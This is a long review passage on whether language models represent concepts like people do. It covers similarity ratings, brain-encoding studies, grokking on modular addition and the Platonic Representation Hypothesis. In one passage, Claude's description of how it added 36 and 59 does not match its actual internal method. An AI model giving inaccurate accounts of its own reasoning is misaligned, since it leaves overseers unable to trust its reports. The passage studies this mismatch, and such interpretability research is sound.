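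Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlations were mostly below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. They conclude that the models capture the boundaries of categories but miss their internal structure.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The main results use embeddings and so ignore context. The layers that best separated categories did even worse on typicality, but that test also relied on a single cosine. Information about typicality could lie along a direction that the overall cosine hides, as it did for Diera and Scherp's synonyms and antonyms. A fairer test would train a probe for typicality or ask the models how good an example of a bird a penguin is.

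The paper's boldest claim is that models compress meaning aggressively while people keep more nuance. It rests on this score, where lower is supposed to be more efficient:

L = I(X; C) + β · D

I(X; C) is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is. If there are N items and group c has n_c members, this equals

log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The weight β, which the researchers set to 1, controls the balance between the two terms. The groups that k-means made from the models' vectors always scored lower than the human categories.

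However, k-means chooses its groups to make D small. Suppose four items have the one-dimensional vectors 0, 1, 9 and 10. K-means puts 0 with 1 and 9 with 10. The first term is 2 − 1 = 1 bit and D is 0.25, so L = 1.25. If people instead group 0 with 9 and 1 with 10, the first term is still 1 bit, but D is 20.25, so L = 21.25. The human grouping looks inefficient only because the distances come from the model, and people may see the items at 0 and 9 as very similar.

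Human categories have no vectors of their own, so calculating D for them requires a model's vectors. The comparison then shows that a model's groups fit its vectors better than human categories do. This is close to what one would expect once the two sets of groups differ, and it is weak evidence about how much nuance people or models keep. A better test would also score both sets of groups using distances from human similarity judgements. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between the compression score and MMLU exam results, so the score doesn't seem to measure a useful kind of efficiency in models either.

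### Do the answers fit together across tasks?

If people have one underlying set of concepts, different tasks should reveal roughly the same structure. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Belgian students had listed the features of each item in Dutch. Americans had chosen which of two words was more similar to a third, or rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7.

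The researchers turned each set of answers into a map, with similar things close together. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled one map to fit another as closely as possible and calculated how much of the variation in distances the two shared:

| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

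People's maps agreed despite differences in language, country and task. Much of GPT-3's incoherence came from its ratings of pairs, since its other two maps agreed fairly well with each other and with the human maps. Perhaps GPT-3 was just bad at using a seven-point scale. The human maps also pool answers from many people, which removes some noise. The items were all tools or reptiles, and the difference between those two categories can account for a large part of any map, so the test is less informative about finer distinctions.

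Suresh and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, that a transformer has no fixed core of concepts because it computes every hidden state from the context. The Llama 3 study gives some evidence against this. The similarities among the model's concepts with one example in the prompt correlated 0.80 with the similarities with 120 examples. The correlation was about 0.97 once the shorter prompt had at least 24 examples. But the task was always to name a concept from its definition, so the study didn't test whether the similarities also hold across tasks.

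Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked what makes some models more human-like than others. They had each of 77 models make 35,000 similarity choices about a set of 128 objects, then compared the resulting maps with a human one. Instruction training was the strongest predictor of how closely a model's map resembled the human one, but wider layers and the ability to read longer texts also predicted it. Larger models were more human-like on average, but size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the other properties. They found much the same pattern with 213 emotion words.

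Models trained on images were no closer to human judgements, and after adjustment for other properties, image training predicted lower likeness. This seems to conflict with the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on visual scales. But few of the 77 models had trained on images, and overall similarity between objects may not depend much on the visual details models learn from them. The study is correlational, so changing one of these properties might not change likeness.

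Instruction training may also have improved the models' answers without changing their concepts. Models without it can do badly on a task even when they have the ability it requires, as in the story experiment. Llama 3's hidden states predicted human judgements well without instruction training, which fits this explanation.

FastText, a far simpler program, did notably well in the same comparison. Several open models also matched people more closely than GPT-5.4 did, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily have more human-like similarities.

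### Why the results conflict

Some of the studies use a model's answers and others use its hidden states, and the two can give different results for the same model. Du and colleagues compared them for 48 objects. Similarities based on the model's choices had a correlation of 0.55 with cosine similarities between hidden states in Llama 3.1, and only 0.38 in Qwen2-VL, which also processes images. Qwen2-VL's choices were much closer to people's judgements (0.70) than its cosine similarities were (0.42). For Llama 3.1, the figures were nearly equal (0.51 and 0.49).

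*From Associations to Activations* (2026) made a larger comparison, with eight models and 5,000 nouns. In one task, a model picked the two words out of 16 that were most closely related to a given word. In the other, it listed the first five words it associated with the given word. Word similarities based on the picks had an average correlation of 0.43 with those in the model's own hidden states, while similarities based on free association had an average correlation of only 0.18. Similarities in the other seven models' hidden states had a much higher correlation with those in the model's hidden states, at 0.74. By this measure, a model's hidden states resemble those of other models more than they resemble the model's own answers.

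Results also depend on which layer researchers examine. When the prompt focused on the word, the picks best matched the hidden states about 30% of the way through the network. When the researchers averaged a word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match came at about 72%. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) found that larger models agreed slightly less with human similarity judgements, and suggests that using only the final layer may explain this. That is plausible, because Tikhomirova and Wulff's probes never did best on the final layer.

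Neither the cosine similarity of hidden states nor a model's answers are clearly the right measure. Cosine similarity counts every part of a hidden state, including parts the model hardly uses for the task. Anthropic's swaps showed that a small part of a hidden state can determine an answer. Answers reflect what the model uses, but also how well it understands the question. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) found that models' memorability ratings for words and sentences did not correlate with human norms until the models received further training on a few hundred examples. A stronger test of likeness would edit the directions that predict human judgements and check whether the model's judgements change as a person's would.

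Another problem is that a model can agree with individual people more than they agree with each other just by giving ratings close to the average. Suppose half of the variation in each person's ratings comes from a view that everyone shares, and half from personal differences. The ratings of two people would then have a correlation of 0.5, while a model that always gave the shared view would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each of them. This may be why GPT-4 was closer to individual raters than they were to each other on six of the seven non-sensorimotor scales.

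Models seem to vary less than people in their word associations. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) collected associations from models at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Every model's answers were less varied than those of 100 people at every temperature. A model can therefore match the typical answer without reproducing the differences between people.

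Comparing people with each other shows how much of the mismatch between models and people is noise. In Bollepally and colleagues' study of figurative language, people agreed with each other about which sentences are alike more than the models agreed with people. Noise may explain some of the models' lower agreement, but it would lower the agreement between people too.

Finally, the human ratings may be in the models' training data, because they are public. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* that nobody outside the companies can check this when the training data is secret. Their models' ratings of word familiarity correlated at 0.8 with people's, and at 0.9 after further training on human ratings. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models had memorised parts of popular psychological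 questionnaires, and that larger models had generally memorised more.

Xu, Peng and colleagues repeated part of their test with other norms. Most correlations were similar, although Gemini's for excitement fell from 0.66 to 0.15. These norms were also public, so the similar correlations don't rule out memorisation.

Memorisation alone would not easily explain why the models did worse on senses and movements, because those ratings were public too. It might still contribute, since lists of pleasant or concrete words are probably more common online than lists of words people associate with their torsos. Researchers are also starting to train models on such ratings deliberately. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) uses for training the same sensory and motor ratings that Xu, Peng and colleagues used as a test. Testing whether such models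 have learned how people experience things, or just what people said in one survey, would require ratings of new words or ratings that people gave after the training data ended.

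## Comparisons with brain activity and reading behaviour

Ratings and similarity choices show only the result of a person's mental processing. To study the processing itself, researchers also compare language models with recordings of people's brain activity or eye movements as they read or listen. A model's hidden states can predict part of this brain activity, and many researchers have taken that as a sign that transformers and brains represent language in similar ways.

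### Predicting the brain from hidden states

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's hidden states. Suppose a person listens to a story in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Active tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood, with a delay of several seconds. The researcher gives the same story to a language model, saves its hidden states and shifts the two records so that they line up. For most of the story, the researcher then fits

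ŷ = Wh + b

where h is the hidden state, ŷ is the predicted activity and W has one row of weights for each voxel. A common way to fit W is the method Gurnee and Tegmark used to predict latitude and longitude, which keeps the weights small. An encoding model is therefore a close relative of a linear probe, with voxels in place of map coordinates. Finally, the researcher predicts the activity for the rest of the story and correlates the predictions with the recording. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, call this correlation the brain score.

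Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because brain recordings are noisy. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could get. Caucheteux and King estimated it from what different people's responses to the same sentences had in common. If a quarter of the variation in a voxel's recording is a response to the text and the rest is noise, a perfect prediction of the response has a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with the recording. A model that gets 0.4 then reaches 80% of the ceiling but accounts for only 16% of the variation in the recording.

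The best-known early result comes from *The neural architecture of language* (2021), which compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people processing language. The best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the variation that the noise ceiling allowed in responses to sentences. Scores measured against the noise ceiling are higher than scores measured against all the variation. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how people process language too.

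### Simple reasons for a high score

A regression with thousands of inputs can use anything that varies with brain activity. Long words take more time to hear, speakers change pace, and activity in the brain's language areas increases with sentence length. Hidden states carry information about all of this, so an encoding model could get a good score from the length, position or timing of words without using their meaning.

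Blood flow changes slowly, so a scan closely resembles the one taken a second or two later. If a researcher picks the test scans at random, nearly all of them have neighbours in the training data, and the regression can do well just because the scans were taken close together. Holding out whole passages prevents this. Samuel Nastase, in *Open reviews* (2025), warns against using scans in scrambled order as a baseline, because scrambling destroys their smoothness and makes the comparison with real data unfair.

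*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) reviews several studies that looked for such explanations. Some found that even untrained transformers can get high scores. A transformer with random weights still gives each token its own vector and has information about the token's position. Other studies shuffled the words in the sentences and found that the scores fell only modestly. In an analysis with better controls, static word embeddings and the rate at which words were presented accounted for most of what transformers could predict.

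*Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* (2024) introduces a study in which Kauf and colleagues systematically altered the sentences to find out which features matter. They concluded that word meanings contribute more to the match with the brain than grammatical structure does. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a consistent result from a comparison in three languages, where FastText's static vectors predicted brain activity as well as or better than mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT.

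The criticisms don't fully explain the brain scores. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) notes that training improves the scores across different architectures, so they don't come only from word identity and position. But *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that successful encoding shows only that hidden states contain brain-relevant information a linear regression can use, not which parts of the states carry it. Much of that information seems to concern the meanings of individual words, which static embeddings also contain. To test whether transformers and the brain combine words in similar ways, researchers need sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning.

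### The same words in different roles

Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences, in six groups of 18. One group starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add details such as a time or a place, which changes the words but not the main event. Others replace the subject, the verb or the object. The most important variants swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which has the same words but describes a very different event.

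Thirty native English speakers read each sentence four times in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has a much stronger magnet than most, and occasionally answered a question about the sentence they had just read. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to check whether the sentences that produced similar brain activity were also the ones that a model treated as similar. They compared four kinds of model:

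- The word-average model takes the mean of the static vectors of a sentence's words and ignores their order.
- The transformer score is the average result for five transformers, including an OpenAI embedding model.
- The graph model turns a sentence into a network of concepts and relations, then counts how many pieces two networks share.
- The role model has GPT-4 label the parts of a sentence as verb, agent (who acts), patient (who is acted on) and so on, then compares static word vectors one role at a time.

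"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" show the difference. Their word averages are identical, so the first model gives them a similarity of 1. The role model compares "bit" with "bit", but "dog" with "man" as the agent and "man" with "dog" as the patient. If "dog" and "man" have a cosine of 0.2, and the verb has a weight of 3 and each noun a weight of 2, the similarity is (3×1 + 2×0.2 + 2×0.2)/7, or about 0.54. (The actual model also adds a constant for roles that occur in both sentences.)

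The sentences form 5,778 pairs. Most of these pairs share few words, so every model could tell many of them apart, and all four had positive correlations with the brain. The harder test used only the 918 pairs from within the same group. The table gives the correlations for those pairs, first with activity in the brain's language network and then with the ratings of 502 other people who judged how similar the sentences were in meaning:

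| | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph model | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role model | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | | 0.838 |

The design explains the negative numbers. Swapping roles keeps the words but changes the meaning, while adding details changes the words but keeps the meaning, so a model that compares only words tends to rank the pairs backwards. Transformers did clearly better than the word average but clearly worse than the role-based model, as Fodor and colleagues had predicted before the study. They conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence representation the way the brain does.

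The ratings make that conclusion harder to accept, because people's own judgements of meaning had almost no correlation with the brain activity on the same 918 pairs. If a low correlation showed that a system represents sentences differently from people, it would show the same about the people who gave the ratings. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed too much, since the raters compared two sentences while the people in the scanner read one at a time. That is reasonable, but it also means that the brain patterns measure something other than what people report when asked about meaning.

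GPT-4's ratings in the study agreed with people's better than any other model's did, and it also supplied the role labels that made the role-based model successful. A transformer can therefore identify who did what to whom. For the other transformers, the test represented each sentence as one vector and compared whole vectors by cosine, which can hide a property that a probe would find easily. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers represent roles, and their claim is about how much the roles affect the overall similarity of two sentences.

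The journal eLife, which published the study with its reviews, called the evidence "solid" but said the sentences were highly controlled and some analyses could be more thorough. One reviewer pointed out that a transformer, Llama 3, matched the brain best when the test included all the pairs. Its best result came from a very early layer, which seemed to reflect the sentences' length and appearance. After the researchers controlled for activity in the visual cortex, Llama 3 fell below the role model on all pairs too.

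The same reviewer was concerned that the models with explicit structure also matched the visual cortex, the graph model most of all, and that their correlations elsewhere shrank under this control. The four models still ranked in the same order. Using a different similarity measure on the same kind of graphs changed the graph model's correlation from positive to negative. The study is good evidence that the brain is sensitive to roles, but weaker evidence about how much transformers in general differ from the brain.

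### From one language to another

A study of 21 languages, published in Nature Neuroscience in November 2026, gives a more favourable picture of the models. *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026) describes it as the first to use multilingual models to predict brain responses across many languages. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier summary of the study. People listened to a passage in their native language in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers took hidden states for the same passages from 20 multilingual models.

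In the first part, the researchers trained encoding models on all but one of 12 languages and tested them on the language left out. In the second part, they collected data from speakers of nine more languages and predicted it with encoding models trained on other recordings. Some of those recordings came from people reading English sentences instead of listening to stories. The predictions were better than chance in both parts, even across language families.

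Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026) cites the preprint's average correlations, which were about 0.23 when the encoding model was trained and tested on the same language and about 0.22 when it was tested on a language it wasn't trained on. Word length and frequency didn't explain the result, and the researchers found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did. Transfer between languages worked best with the language models that gave a sentence and its translations the most similar vectors. These results are much harder to attribute to the form of words than a high score in English alone would be, and they fit Anthropic's finding that Claude uses some of the same features for "small" in English, French and Chinese.

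A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to only about 5% of the variation, though noise accounts for an unknown part of the rest. Each language also had only two or three participants. Nastase reviewed the first version of the preprint and was positive overall, but raised several problems with the design. The study used 12 of the 45 languages in an earlier data set and excluded people whose responses didn't correlate with those of others who heard the same language. It also located each person's language network with an English task, which could favour tissue that responds to several languages and make the languages look more alike than they are.

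The encoding models also predicted very little detail, because de Varda and colleagues averaged the activity over the whole language network and over participants, leaving one number for each moment. Hidden states that predict when this number rises or falls must carry information relevant to the brain's response in many languages. But predicting it can't show that a model arranges its concepts as the brain does, because two very different arrangements could produce the same average.

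A smaller study, *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025), kept more of the detail by fitting a separate regression to each voxel. It used brain recordings of English, Chinese and French speakers who had listened to the same story. Encoding models trained on speakers of one language also predicted activity in speakers of the others. Language models trained on different languages had similar internal spaces, especially in their middle layers. *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (Gallant Lab, 2026) reports that people who read stories in both English and Chinese used largely the same representations for both, but that even within one person, finer details differed between the languages.

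These results are compatible with Fodor and colleagues' study. A model may encode what a passage is about in a form that predicts brain activity for both Vietnamese and French, yet give too little weight to who did what to whom.

### A storyteller and 22 listeners

When someone tells a story, part of the activity in the listeners' brains follows the activity in the speaker's. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, asked which aspects of meaning account for this. They used MEG, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. They scanned a Mandarin speaker telling eight stories, and later scanned 22 people listening to them.

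Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the stories' 766 nouns and verbs on ten scales, such as emotion, space and animacy (how alive something is). For each scale, the researchers estimated the part of the speaker's brain activity that varied with the ratings, then used it to predict the listeners' activity, after accounting for the sounds of speech.

The models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity about as well as the human ratings did, with no significant difference overall. All of these ratings did better than random ratings given to the same words at the same moments, so the timing of the words can't explain the result. The researchers then compared how the ten scales related to each other in the brain patterns, and here the models differed from people, most of all on animacy. GPT-4 and its successors were closer to the human pattern than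 GPT-3.5.

Hong and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the variation explained by the human ratings alone by the variation explained by the human ratings and one of a model's scales together. A value of 1 means that the model's scale explained no additional variation. Overlap was lowest for emotion, and more capable models did no better on it. The researchers suggest that emotion, animacy and social meaning depend on bodily and social experience that the models lack.

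But a low overlap means that the model's ratings predicted some human brain activity that the human ratings did not, which is an odd reason to call the model less human. The model's emotion ratings may contain something true about the listeners that 20 raters missed. The method may also have made it easy for an extra scale to improve the prediction, because it merged all ten human scales into one prediction before adding the model's scale separately.

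The emotion result contrasts with Xu, Peng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness agreed almost perfectly with people's. The two studies used different words and measures, so both can be right, but together they don't support a general claim that models fail specifically on emotion. Hong and colleagues' study used ratings of single words out of context instead of hidden states, and brain activity from only one speaker. It shows fairly convincingly that two sets of ratings can predict brain activity equally well and still have different structures.

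### Predictable words and difficult sentences

Eye movements are easier to record than brain activity, and they show where a reader has trouble. Researchers usually compare them with a word's surprisal, which they calculate from a language model's probabilities:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

A word with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. People generally spend longer on words with higher surprisal. If reading difficulty came entirely from predicting the next word, surprisal should also account for the trouble people have with garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" makes that impossible. They then have to work out that the horse that fell is one that someone raced past the barn.

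A 2026 eye-tracking study compared how 368 adults read with the predictions of more than 400 language models. Predictability explained how people first recognised words, but not how they reread difficult sentences. Because the study used so many models, this failure is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

The difference makes sense given how transformers work. When a reader reaches "fell", they can look back at "raced" and reinterpret it. In a model that generates text, the hidden states for "raced" can't change once "fell" arrives, so any correction has to happen in the hidden states for "fell" and the words after it. The model may still end up with the right interpretation. Surprisal is a single number calculated from the model's output, and it can't show whether the later hidden states contain the same meaning that a person reaches by rereading. The eye movements are therefore better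 evidence of a difference in processing than of a difference in the resulting meaning.

### Does a match show a shared mechanism?

Some researchers think these matches show that people and models process language in similar ways, beyond sharing information. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, including Nastase, titled their 2022 paper *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. The argument has some force because engineers built language models to predict text, without using brain data, so they didn't design in any resemblance to the brain. If both systems learn by predicting words, they may have arrived at similar solutions. In 2026, Nastase and co-authors debated with Murphy whether matching activity shows a shared mechanism.

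But different mechanisms can produce matching signals. A mercury thermometer's readings predict those of an electronic one almost perfectly because both respond to temperature, but one works by the expansion of a liquid and the other by a change in electrical resistance. Brains and language models likewise respond to the same text. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) argues that any sufficiently capable model trained on rich data will capture structure that is also present in brain responses, even if it works very differently from the brain. It leaves open whether the match comes from a shared goal of prediction or just from exposure to the same structure in the world. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) also holds that accurate predictions of brain activity don't imply the same algorithm or learning history.

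The evidence for prediction as the shared mechanism is mixed. Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, and de Varda and colleagues found the same within languages. In the first version of the 21-language study, however, how well a model predicted words didn't seem to be related to how well its encoding models transferred to new languages, according to Nastase's review. In the three-language comparison with FastText, surprisal didn't explain why some layers matched the brain better than others. Antonello and Huth propose another explanation in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* (2024): learning to predict text leads a model to discover features that are useful for many purposes, including predicting brain activity. The brain could then use the same features without having learned them by predicting words.

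Better correlations alone would not make a convincing case for a shared mechanism. In a language model, researchers can swap one concept for another, such as Texas for California, and check whether the answer changes to match. Nobody can yet make such a precise swap in a person's brain, so researchers can't check whether the brain reaches its answer by the same steps.

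## Whether the representations account for what the models can do

In 2026, language models prove new theorems and finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, but they still fall short on some ordinary professional work. A good explanation of their abilities should cover both the successes and the unevenness. Hinton attributes the successes to hidden states that capture what a text is about.

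Finding semantic representations in a capable model doesn't show that they make it capable. Stronger evidence would be that an ability appears in training when the representation does, fails when researchers remove the representation, and varies with it from one model to another. The Karel model's share of correct programs rose together with the probes' scores, which is consistent with the representations contributing to the ability. But the orbit model predicted planets almost perfectly without a usable law of gravity, and Word2Vec, which can't write programs, sorts objects into human categories about as well as current models do.

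### A network that adds on a circle

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. This is addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised its training data. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement that researchers call grokking.

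Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines two numbers using these identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network already has every value on the right-hand sides, so it can calculate the left-hand sides, which give the position of the sum on the circle. Sine and cosine repeat after every full turn, so the network never needs a separate step to subtract 113.

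On an ordinary clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and five is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of their sum, 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives the sine, (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score based on

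cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. But on a single circle with k = 1, a candidate that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network separates the two more clearly by adding scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and a candidate off by one would score about −2.

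When the researchers erased these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Erasing all the others slightly improved its performance. The circles therefore pass the removal test about as clearly as any representation could.

The circles developed gradually while the network still held its memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as training removed the memorised ones by penalising large weights. Without such a penalty, this jump didn't happen. An ability can therefore show up in test scores well after the mechanism behind it has formed.

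Researchers still disagree about some of the steps. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that the first layer of such networks adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of computing the angle of the sum directly. The resulting vector points halfway between the two numbers' angles, so it still carries information about their sum, but its length depends on how far apart the points are and is close to zero when they are nearly opposite. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) looked for traces of this method in the output scores of networks that add modulo 31. Accounting for the method explained at most another 0.12% of the variation in those scores, compared with 19% in artificial scores built to follow it. The studies examined different networks at different stages, so both findings could be right, and neither casts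 doubt on the finding that the networks represent numbers as points on circles.

The circles also show that a representation can explain a model's success without resembling a human one. Nobody learns to count in the order of the circle for k = 14, where 8 is next to 0 because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of 113.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models also use unfamiliar methods for ordinary sums. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another computes its last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Claude also has a mechanism that handles the last two digits together. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

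When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. This explanation didn't match its calculation because Claude learned to add by predicting the results of sums, but learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Nothing in its training required the two to match. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of how it got an answer, although people can also be wrong about how they reached a conclusion.

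Claude's method of addition partly resembles the one taught in school. Its path for the last digit works much like adding the ones column, but Claude uses a rough estimate instead of carrying. The paths also represent real properties of the numbers, which helps explain why Claude can add pairs of numbers it never saw together in training.

### Do better models become more alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog are two shadows of the same world, so a model that gets better at predicting either images or text should capture more of that world. Models that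 can do more tasks should also have more similar representations, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

Huh and colleagues support this with a proof about an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some training methods push the dot product of two items' vectors towards

log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

plus a constant. This measures how much more often x and y occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and descriptions match one to one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. A model of pictures and a model of text would then learn the same similarities. The authors accept that real data doesn't meet this condition. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and it is hard to imagine a picture that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

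The researchers tested the hypothesis on real models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each item, the researchers found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then calculated the share of items that appeared in both lists. Two shared items gave a score of 0.2. Chance would give about 0.01.

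Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores. They also tended to do better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper does not settle whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

Later tests narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can score higher simply because they have longer vectors and more layers to choose from. They estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs so that captions no longer matched images. After they corrected for it, most of the evidence that the models' overall structure was converging disappeared, but the models still agreed on which items were neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for choosing the best layers may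 have removed the trend, so the models' overall structure could still be converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found that the trend weakens as the test requires closer agreement about distances.

Even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse, because vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. In a collection of 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might find another car in the same pose, while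 a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items, agreement between vision and language models hardly changed with the collection's size.

The evidence conflicts about what the shared structure consists of. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the agreement between vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms with different wording. The second result looks more like word association than a deeper shared understanding, though four models are a small sample.

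The most useful test is whether language models' agreement with vision models still rises as the language models improve. Koepke and colleagues found that this agreement had levelled off for recent models when they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace much of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative. With detailed descriptions written by people, the correlation between agreement and scores on the MMLU exam was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after a model had cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

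With the detailed descriptions, agreement also correlated with scores on a set of school science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on mathematics problems. That makes sense, because pictures contain a lot of information about animals and weather and very little about algebra. The mathematics result also limits what the hypothesis can explain, since the models' most striking recent achievements are in mathematics. Even for general knowledge, the correlation may arise because better training data improves both the test scores and the agreement.

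An intervention gives better evidence that models use the shared structure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, which Anthropic also used to swap "spider" for "ant". It reports that a single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligns these directions between language and vision models. The researchers also took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to another model's representation of part of an image. The second model, which processes both images and text, then named that object in that part of the image. However, developers often build such models from a language model, so some of the similarity may come from shared training on text.

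In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that similar hidden states don't imply similar reasoning. They compared 14 language models on 800 problems, using a measure of overall similarity that runs from 0 to 1. The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), though the pattern was reversed for mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models converge because they represent reality correctly. But in another comparison, networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so a high score on this measure is poor evidence of shared learning.

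Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model to predict whether another would answer correctly. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe relied on changed at most 5.5% of answers. They conclude that the models share this information without using it. But a model can work out an answer without representing whether it will be right, so the result is weak evidence about whether it uses its representation of the problem.

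### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to connect representations with abilities. They take understanding to mean grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three levels of it. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, or tracks facts that change, such as the positions of discs in Othello. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them, as when the circles replaced the memorised sums.

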